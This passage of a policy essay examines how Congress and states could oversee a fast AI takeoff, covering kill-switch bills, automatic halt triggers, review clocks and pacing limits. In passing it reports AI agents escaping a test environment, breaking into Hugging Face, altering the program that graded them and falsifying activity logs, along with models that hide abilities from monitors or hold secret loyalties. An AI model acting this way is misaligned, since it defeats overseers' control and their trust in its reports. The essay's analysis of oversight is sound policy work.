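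Some of these commitments have worked. In May 2025, Anthropic had ambiguous evidence about whether its Claude Opus 4 model would help people with little training make biological weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it turned on the stricter protections its policy required, even though this put the company at some disadvantage.

Other rules have weakened as they became more burdensome to follow. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone would not help if less careful developers continued. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's recent filing with financial regulators, in which the company warns that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

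A company can reasonably revise a policy it wrote when it knew less. Anthropic's argument about competitors is also serious, since a pause by one company might only change which company leads. But if a company can rewrite its own rule when it reaches the threshold, it still makes the decision at that point. These commitments are more useful as drafts for a law, because they show which abilities companies know how to test for.

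### The state laws and work inside companies

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, protect employees who raise concerns, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed that ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks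 and incident reports.

All of these duties apply without anyone in government deciding anything. But a fast takeoff would start with systems that companies use only internally. Chan and colleagues argue, citing SB 53 and RAISE, that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. California requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and they don't have to include how much of the research is done by AI systems. If AI progress became ten times faster, two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen between quarterly summaries.

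Neither law stops a training run. If the self-automating project reported its deception tests to California officials the same afternoon, they would know about the danger, but the run would continue.

### Which of the new proposals are automatic?

Four proposals from the second half of 2026 would go further. None was law in early December.

| Proposal | Status | Would work without a new decision | Would need a new decision |
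|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Kelly's framework | Published plan | Safeguards for each hazard level, once agencies have set the levels | Setting the levels and placing each model in one |
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee since July | A working off switch and incident reports within 15 days, once the department has written the rules | Ordering a shutdown |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy's SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November, bill text to follow | Safety frameworks, incident reports and testing before release or broad internal use | Emergency orders |
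| Expert report for Governor Newsom | Recommendations to California | Continuous audits, incident reports and proof that the off switch works | Ordering a shutdown |

Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would sort AI models into hazard levels, borrowing from how the government classifies nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the companies would review safeguards while developers were still building a model. Once the levels existed, a more dangerous model would need stronger protection whatever the president thought. But the framework specifies no consequence if the agencies miss their six-month deadline for setting the levels, a problem Congress solved for hazardous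 waste.

The off-switch bill is the most fully drafted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large developers to keep the ability to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would have 90 days to write those rules, again with no default if it missed the deadline. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity agency within the department would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The secretary could order a shutdown after an incident, but would not have to. The bill does set a default in one small part, which lets a company ask the department to reconsider an order. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand.

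The bill would probably miss the self-automating project. It covers companies that sell access to a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a new system that a company used only for its own research. Hiding abilities from a monitoring mechanism would count as an incident only outside structured testing, and the project's evidence of deception came from tests. The breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, also began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive in January.

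The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling this gap. According to Kornbluh, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. If the final text forbids broad internal use until the tests are complete, the self-automating project could not have put its system in charge of the research without passing them. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but an official would still have to use those powers. The sponsors are asking experts to comment, so the important definitions may change.

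Newsom's experts proposed that state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest companies, and that companies prove their shutdown controls work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* confirms that these are still recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, so their adoption will depend on his successor and the legislature. Congress could also override them. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit, risk-disclosure and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

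Lawmakers have put more effort into creating powers to shut down AI systems than into deciding what should trigger them. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it remains unclear who would use these powers, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The existing drafts set very different thresholds. Lieu and Moran's bill counts unintended behaviour as an incident if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anthropic's draft bill applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A trigger that requires people to have died would come far too late in an intelligence explosion, which might cause no visible harm until the systems involved were very hard to control.

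### A trigger that is 44 days late

A better trigger would measure the research itself. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research contributions made by AI systems and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Congress could, for instance, require a company to stop expanding its automated research and submit to outside tests once AI systems complete half of its research with only high-level supervision.

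Suppose companies report this share every month, and the government then takes 14 days to check the figure. If a company crosses the threshold just after sending a report, the rule won't apply for 44 days, because the next report is 30 days away and the check takes another 14. If AI were progressing three times as fast as today, it would make as much progress in those 44 days as it now makes in 132. At ten times today's pace, it would make as much as it now makes in 440. The table shows the longest delay under other schedules.

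| Reports and checks | Longest delay | Progress at triple pace | Progress at tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 14-day check | 44 days | 132 days | 440 days |
| Weekly, 14-day check | 21 days | 63 days | 210 days |
| Weekly, 2-day check | 9 days | 27 days | 90 days |
| Daily, 2-day check | 3 days | 9 days | 30 days |

Daily reports are practical only if software collects the figures automatically. Congress could save more time by starting the halt when the company reports and having the check done during the halt. It could also lower the threshold to allow for the delay. At Anthropic, the share completed with only high-level supervision rose by about seven percentage points every 44 days between March and August 2026. A legislature that wanted to act at 50% would therefore need a trigger at about 43%, or lower if the share was rising faster by then.

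These calculations assume that someone recognises what the figures mean. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues say companies should measure and record delays like this two-month gap. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, so an outside agency would probably have taken longer.

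### False alarms and gaming

An automatic halt will sometimes stop research that was safe. Suppose testers check 20 advanced systems every month, and 2% of the checks wrongly find deception. That is 240 checks and about five false alarms a year. If one system a year really is deceptive and the testers catch it, about five of the six halts would be mistakes. Companies would soon call on Congress to repeal the rule.

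Requiring two separate teams to agree would cut false alarms to about one every ten years if the teams' mistakes were unrelated. It would also miss more real cases, nearly a fifth of them if each team alone misses a tenth. The right balance depends on how much harm a halt does. Stock exchanges can tolerate false alarms because a pause lasts 15 minutes and stops every competitor at once, whereas a two-week halt at one AI company helps its rivals. The automatic step should therefore be small at first, such as forbidding the company to start training a successor, with a full stop only if a second team confirms the result.

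Companies would also have many ways to stay just below a threshold. They could split one large training run into several, have employees approve work they hadn't read so that it counted as closely supervised, or move the research to a subsidiary. Volkswagen similarly fooled regulators for years with software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. An AI system might do this without its developer's knowledge. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's agents changed the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs.

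Whoever controls the measurements can therefore decide whether the rule applies. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that rules only move discretion to the people who define, take and verify the measurements. A president who couldn't cancel the halt could still replace the official who certified the tests, and a company that paid its own auditor could look for a more lenient one. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying inspectors from a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own inspectors.

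### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies publish two numbers for each new generation of AI. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review that the team specified in advance.

Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a system and outsiders take 77 days to check it, which is how long METR spent at Anthropic. The review finishes before the next system is ready. If the company cuts its building time to 45 days and checking still takes 77, it will finish the successor about a month before the review of the original ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that pile up "review debt". They warn against treating the ratio between the two times as a measure of safety, because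 a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

The numbers are only a warning. To turn them into a standing rule, each company would also say in advance which tests it must complete and which open questions it must settle before starting the next generation. A company could publish all this next week without a new law, and would reveal little to competitors. Making the rule binding is harder, because a company that bound only itself would fall behind. Companies would also be tempted to start the building clock late or declare a review complete too soon, so the proposal hands both clocks to an outside supervisor as soon as one exists.

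Congress would find the clocks much easier to follow than benchmark scores. A committee member who couldn't judge a deception test could still ask why a company was training a new system before anyone had finished examining the last one.

### Would early rules lock in mistakes?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments know too little about AI to write ambitious rules for it. He told the podcaster Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". Once a law exists, companies, officials and interest groups organise around it, and a poor choice becomes hard to undo. Legislators might focus on AI systems escaping control when the real danger was a few companies gaining too much power. They might also hinder freely available models, which could help spread that power. Ball expects professions that fear for their jobs to capture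 a central regulator. He also thinks a government needs more confidence in a forecast to impose it on millions of people than a person needs to act on it privately.

Thresholds based on computing power illustrate Ball's concern. They were a convenient guide to a model's abilities when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, but they miss improvements to finished models. Ball prefers rules that apply to companies based on their research spending. He also makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers. He opposed an earlier California bill in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, partly because the new reasoning models had impressed him.

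Legislators can partly address this by scheduling revisions to the rules. Lieu and Moran's bill would make the department update its definitions every year, and SB 53 has a state agency recommend changes annually. Trading halts are an encouraging precedent, since regulators corrected thresholds that were too low in 1997 and too high in 2010. But they had decades, and markets changed fairly slowly. At a tenfold pace, an annual review would come after ten years' worth of AI progress. Letting officials adjust a threshold whenever they like would be quicker, but would also let a president raise it just before a favoured company reached it. A compromise would let officials tighten a threshold at once but require a vote in Congress to loosen it.

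IFP makes a different argument, that conditional rules don't require people to agree about the future. Someone who doubts that automated research will ever speed up much can accept a strict rule that applies only above a high threshold, because they don't expect any company to reach it, and the same rule gives someone who fears an intelligence explosion a safeguard before one starts.

Ball is right to oppose detailed rules for technology that doesn't exist yet. But his argument that democratic governments should react to problems instead of anticipating them is much weaker for a fast takeoff, because it assumes they will have time to react. Waiting can also lock in mistakes. If AI systems take over the research before anyone has to report it, companies will have built their businesses around working that way by the time a reporting rule arrives.

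### Which choices suit a rule?

A rule works best when outsiders can measure the condition, the right response is nearly always the same, and a mistake is easy to correct. Testing and reporting rules fit well. A company that tests a safe system loses some time and money, and one that reports a harmless incident loses even less. A rule for informing Congress would fit too. It could require the government to send every serious test result to the relevant committees the day it received it, so that no official had to choose whether to share bad news.

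A rule also works well for releasing a model, provided the default is to wait. If testers are slow, the company can still release the model later. Internal use is similar but harder to police.

The case for halting automated research is less clear-cut, since a rival might gain on the company that stops. A short automatic halt still makes sense for a few well-defined events, such as a system interfering with its own off switch. The self-automating project's ambiguous test results could justify an automatic pause of a few days before the next training run. Deciding whether to end the research or let it resume for good means judging how much risk the country should accept, and Congress can't settle that with a threshold set years earlier. Taking over a company or its computers also needs a fresh decision, because it gives the government control of the system and would be hard to undo.

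Rules are a poor way to bargain with a rival. If China knew that the United States would automatically pause whenever China offered to, it could time its offer for when a pause would hurt the United States most. Negotiators have to judge whether the other side is sincere and what it would accept. Congress could still require the president to report any talks within days.

Decisions to use force are the least suited to standing rules. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the warning to his superiors as an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

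## Can scrutiny be made faster, or AI development slower?

Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a warning that did not fit his instructions. Some decisions about AI, such as whether the self-automating project may resume permanently after a halt, will need the same kind of judgement. Congress could gain time for these decisions if its members learned and argued faster, or if AI progressed more slowly while they deliberated.

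Faster legislation and slower AI development are interchangeable in principle, because the amount AI advances while a legislature passes a law equals the pace of AI progress multiplied by the time the law takes. If Congress took half as long and AI progressed at half the speed, AI would advance only a quarter as far in that time. But Congress can reorganise itself without anyone's permission, while slowing AI down would require the cooperation of the companies and probably China.

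### Eight people in a secure room

A president can already brief Congress's Gang of Eight on secret programmes within hours, but such briefings can achieve little. From October 2001, the Bush administration intercepted some of Americans' international calls and emails without court warrants, and told only a few members of Congress. After a briefing in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

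In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme as lawful, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then the president's lawyer, later testified that the leaders had agreed it should continue. Several Democrats who were in the room denied this, and the leaders had held no vote that could settle the matter.

Briefings sometimes change a plan. In 2004 the administration reportedly scaled back a secret scheme to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, objected. As a last resort, a member can also go public, because the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But colleagues can expel a member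 who does this, and a member who couldn't ask an expert might not know which details were dangerous to reveal.

Eight legislators could be briefed on the deception test results for the self-automating project and call the president the same afternoon, though the people briefing them might already have taken a side. Congress could fix Rockefeller's problem by letting each of the eight bring a technical adviser with a security clearance. It could also let any two of the legislators from different parties share the results with the full committees.

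### A committee, a commission and a technical staff

Proposals from late 2026 would involve more people. The table compares them with the Gang of Eight.

| Body | What it could learn | What it could say publicly | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | What the president chooses to tell it | Almost nothing | Nothing, except by persuasion |
| Joint select committee | Whatever it could demand by subpoena, if Congress gave it that power | Hearings and reports, without the secrets | Nothing by itself, but it could draft a law |
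| Baird's commission | Mostly what companies and agencies shared | A first report after six months | Nothing |
| Technical office for Congress | What its experts could work out from documents and tests | Published studies | Nothing |

The Center for American Progress argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the threat from automated AI research is urgent enough to warrant a joint select committee, a temporary committee with members from both chambers of Congress. Responsibility for AI is now split among committees on commerce, science, intelligence, homeland security and the armed services, so several may question the same company while none covers the whole subject. Members of a single committee could learn the subject before an emergency.

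If the 2011 committee on budget savings had approved a bill, both chambers would have had to vote on it by a fixed date, without amendments or a filibuster. An AI committee with the same privilege could get a law through in days, which would be very useful in a fast takeoff. But the 2011 committee had six members from each party, and they never agreed on a bill. A vote without amendments would also give everyone outside the committee the same poor choice that most members had over the CARES Act.

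In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026), who advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, proposes a bipartisan commission. Its members would include committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and business, including AI developers. The commission would ask what the government can already do and what it needs to build, what developers owe the public and how to enforce it, who should share information with whom, and which international agreements are most urgent. It would also consider what emergency action the government could take in the meantime. Baird would require independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission's report.

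Her main precedent is the response to the attacks of September 2001. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, set up a task force that within six months drafted a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information. It is encouraging that some agencies began following the plan before the official 9/11 Commission had finished, but the resulting law did not pass until December 2004, 39 months after the attacks. Her other example is a 1990s commission that rightly told the intelligence agencies to concentrate on threats such as terrorism. Its advice came years before the attacks but did not prevent them. Six months is a reasonable time for the AI commission's first report if AI progresses at the pace METR measured, but in a fast takeoff its members would have to finish before the emergency began.

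Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974 and studied subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for rebuilding the office and reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 in total.

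The office could contradict the executive on secret technology. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist with access to classified information, who concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be the basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but outside experts reviewed it at the office's request and supported Carter. A similar office could tell legislators whether the deception tests on the self-automating project were any good. However, the original office's full studies often took a year or more, so an AI version would need staff who followed the leading companies continuously.

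Those staff could save months if they didn't have to start from scratch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Congress could ask for the same access. METR has published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, which would show Congress where to start. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers, but that is a poor reason to withhold the evidence from a committee that can keep secrets. Legislators would still need help interpreting it, since METR found that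 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

### Overseeing a project that the government runs

If the government ran the leading AI project, officials would rely less on a company for information, but Congress might have a harder time getting it. The best precedent for congressional oversight of such a project is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. The law required the civilian commission in charge of nuclear weapons to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do.

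The committee knew far more than Congress had known about the Manhattan Project, and it did much of its work in secret. But being well informed did not make its members cautious. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, against the advice of the commission's scientific advisers. Over time the committee came to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee might come to admire its project in the same way, especially if the project employed people in its members' districts.

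Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whose report on AI-enabled coups described how insiders might seize power, recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing advanced capabilities among several independent bodies. For a government-run project, Congress could require:

- an inspector who works inside the project and reports to both parties
- records of every instruction to the most capable systems, stored where the project's managers can't delete them
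- approval from two separate offices before anyone uses a system for surveillance, cyberattacks or political work
- access for Congress and the courts to systems about as capable as the president's.

The inspector could learn almost everything and alert legislators on the day something went wrong, but stopping the project would still require an official's decision or a vote. Congress would have more leverage over the project than over a private company, because the project would need public money. It could release that money every two months rather than every year, so that the project would need its agreement to continue.

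### AI that reads for legislators

Senators had a few hours to review the 880-page CARES Act. In that time, an AI assistant could have summarised it, compared it with the previous draft and listed the largest payments. In September 2025 the House announced that thousands of its staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Better tools could compare companies' safety reports, find contradictions in testimony and draft amendments overnight.

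But reading was only part of the delay in 1933, 2008 and 2020. Members also had to hear from voters, bargain and decide what they could defend. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, whether people would keep up with AI systems thinking a hundred times faster. He replied that people would still think at their own speed but AI assistants would help, so the answer was somewhere in between. A committee with good assistants might do a month's preparation in a few days, but it probably couldn't build trust between two hostile parties that fast.

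The assistant might also come from the company Congress is investigating. A model with a secret loyalty could leave an unfavourable test result out of a summary, and a legislator without time to read the original would not know. Staff could ask models from several companies, check a random sample by hand, and plant known errors in documents to see which assistants catch them. These checks work best against ordinary mistakes. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, and a system able to deceive its developers might recognise a planted error as a test.

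A later government could misuse these tools. Suppose Congress paid for software that read every executive-branch memo about AI and flagged possible lawbreaking. A later president could use it against officials who had criticised the White House, much as Rozenshtein imagines a model checking memos against the president's wishes. Congress could reduce the danger by running the software itself, limiting it to a list of legal questions and making the authorisation temporary. But a later Congress, possibly controlled by the president's party, could remove these safeguards.

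### Could AI speed up a public argument?

Other tools try to help citizens find agreement. The best-known experiments come from Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published them in *Science* in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought people could reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. It works like this:

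1. A handful of people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The participants criticise the winning statement.
5. The system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

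The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, some participants acted as mediators and wrote statements for their groups. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The winning statements kept the majority's position but included points from those who disagreed. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

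The success was real but modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that misunderstood the deception tests could agree on a statement that was well written but wrong. Participants also had no power over policy. In a later essay, several of the researchers suggested that such a system could ease the trade-off between wide participation, careful deliberation and an equal voice for everyone, but they did not propose replacing elected representatives with it.

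A larger trial ran in Warren County, Kentucky, in early 2025. Residents spent about a month submitting ideas for the area's future and voting on one another's, and Google's AI tools helped sort the results. Nearly 8,000 people took part, roughly a tenth of Bowling Green's population, and cast over a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. More than half of the ideas won support from at least 80% of those who voted on them. Participants volunteered, so they weren't a representative sample, and suggestions for a town are easier to agree on than whether to let a dangerous project continue. A month is also long for a fast takeoff. The same method could work in a few days if officials had recruited a representative group and taught it the basics beforehand.

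Some people would go further and have AI systems represent citizens who don't have time to take part. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that each citizen could have a software agent that learned their preferences and voted on bills for them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a related idea in 2024 by interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and building a model of each person from the transcript. The models matched about 69% of people's answers to a standard social survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the models were about 85% as accurate as the people were.

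These models could produce answers in seconds, but the survey mostly asked about subjects on which people already had opinions. Hardly anyone has a settled view on an ambiguous deception test. A perfect model of Kennedy's advisers on the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis would probably have recommended bombing, because it would not have reflected how four days of argument changed their minds.

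A model could instead estimate what people would think after hearing the arguments, but no one could check the estimate without holding the debate. Voters also could not punish a model that misjudged their views, or know whether its developer had adjusted it. Such models could help a committee find out quickly which arguments worry people, but it would be dangerous to substitute them for the committee's vote.

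### Four proposals for slowing down

Even the best of these tools would save only days or weeks. In 2026, forecasters, legislators and people inside the leading AI companies also proposed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities increase.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet, but it asks for tools that could slow automated AI development | Not specified |
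| Plan A | Automated research and secrecy about it | Each country over its own companies, with other countries checking |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI, systems with listed warning signs, and advanced AI development | Probably a new federal department |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How capable new models may become | Not specified |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, warned that automated research might improve AI faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatories by 2 August. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, emphasises that the signatories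 wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

The signatures matter because these employees know the technology and have reasons to want their companies to succeed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all of them slowed, but none can risk slowing alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but said he would also like companies to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. But an agreement among competitors could break antitrust law, so the companies might need the government's help to cooperate.

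Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is far more detailed. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles to Rodriguez and Cox. First, countries ban intelligence explosions to buy time. Second, companies publish how they train their systems, though customers' conversations stay private. Third, advanced AI spreads across many companies and countries. Fourth, the slowdown has to be reversible, so if the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres built since the deal began.

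Under Plan A, the world pauses in the mid-2030s with AI that outperforms top human experts, and the pause can continue if the safety problems remain unsolved. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like this at 5% to 20%, and he thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of catastrophe. When Axios' *First look* asked about a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, he replied that it was still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably wouldn't listen.

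He also supports smaller steps, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. A company that now uses 60% for research would have to cut that by two-thirds. If experiments and labour matter about equally, as Cotra assumed, it would make discoveries at about 58% of its old rate with the same human staff. Once AI did all the research, labour would also fall by two-thirds, because AI researchers run on the same computers, and discoveries would slow to a third of their old rate. Progress at ten times today's rate would slow to a little over three times. If Congress then passed another law in 13 days, AI would make about six weeks' worth of progress at today's rate in that time. Anthropic's proposed figures on computing power could help inspectors check the rule.

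Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the title suggests, a broad list of traits could cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the takeoff itself and leave most existing uses alone, but legislators would have to define how much help from AI counts as self-improvement. Newsweek reports that Sanders told CNN AI had become a major issue in the midterm campaigns and the question was whether members would "wake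 up fast enough".

### OpenAI's speed limit and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition is good for customers and countries, but that humanity also has an interest in keeping control. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal does say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI also said that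 pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, came at a "real competitive cost".

The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies from training models below a certain perplexity. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it keeps falling smoothly as models improve, whereas many benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly.

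Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who suggested the measure, had both signed the July letter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one would make a poor limit by itself. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from feedback. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

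Kaplan also thinks companies could worsen a model's perplexity at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they would probably miss some subtler ones.

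His last criticism is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor it deserve as much attention as performance.

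Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but would still welcome the limit, provided an independent body judged compliance. They see it as a start that companies could extend. But they worry that companies could discover better training methods and save them up. If the limit then failed or someone stole the methods, AI could make up years of delayed progress very quickly, so Congress would have more time now but less later. They would also restrict research on training methods for this reason.

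### Can one country slow down?

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that China might not slow down too. Plan A relies on advanced AI needing a lot of specialised chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new centre. *Introducing Plan A* explains that auditors would also work in chip factories, so that each side could account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5%, its secret project would have about 1/66 of the computing power at its declared sites.

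Inspections like these have worked before. For 13 years, under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. But a missile is easier to recognise than a training run, and the monitoring devices for data centres still need development. Governments would have to start installing them well before a takeoff.

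Counting chips also can't detect a more efficient training method. In the online discussion of the plan, a reader told the AI Futures Project that someone might find a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may publish. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant asked what would stop either government from secretly using such a method once both had it. Plan A tries to slow research on methods, and some of its defenders think most improvements need large computers anyway. If they are wrong, the deal would last only as long as both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other.

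Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so they would slow down too. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on this, an American slowdown would give them less to copy.

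If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies didn't slow at all, a two-month American lead would last four months. That is plenty of time to pass an emergency law and make China a first serious offer, but not to pass an ordinary law. A modest slowdown at home is therefore reasonable even if China's response is uncertain, as long as Congress reviews it before the lead is gone. A slowdown lasting a decade would require a deal with China.

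### What would people lose by waiting?

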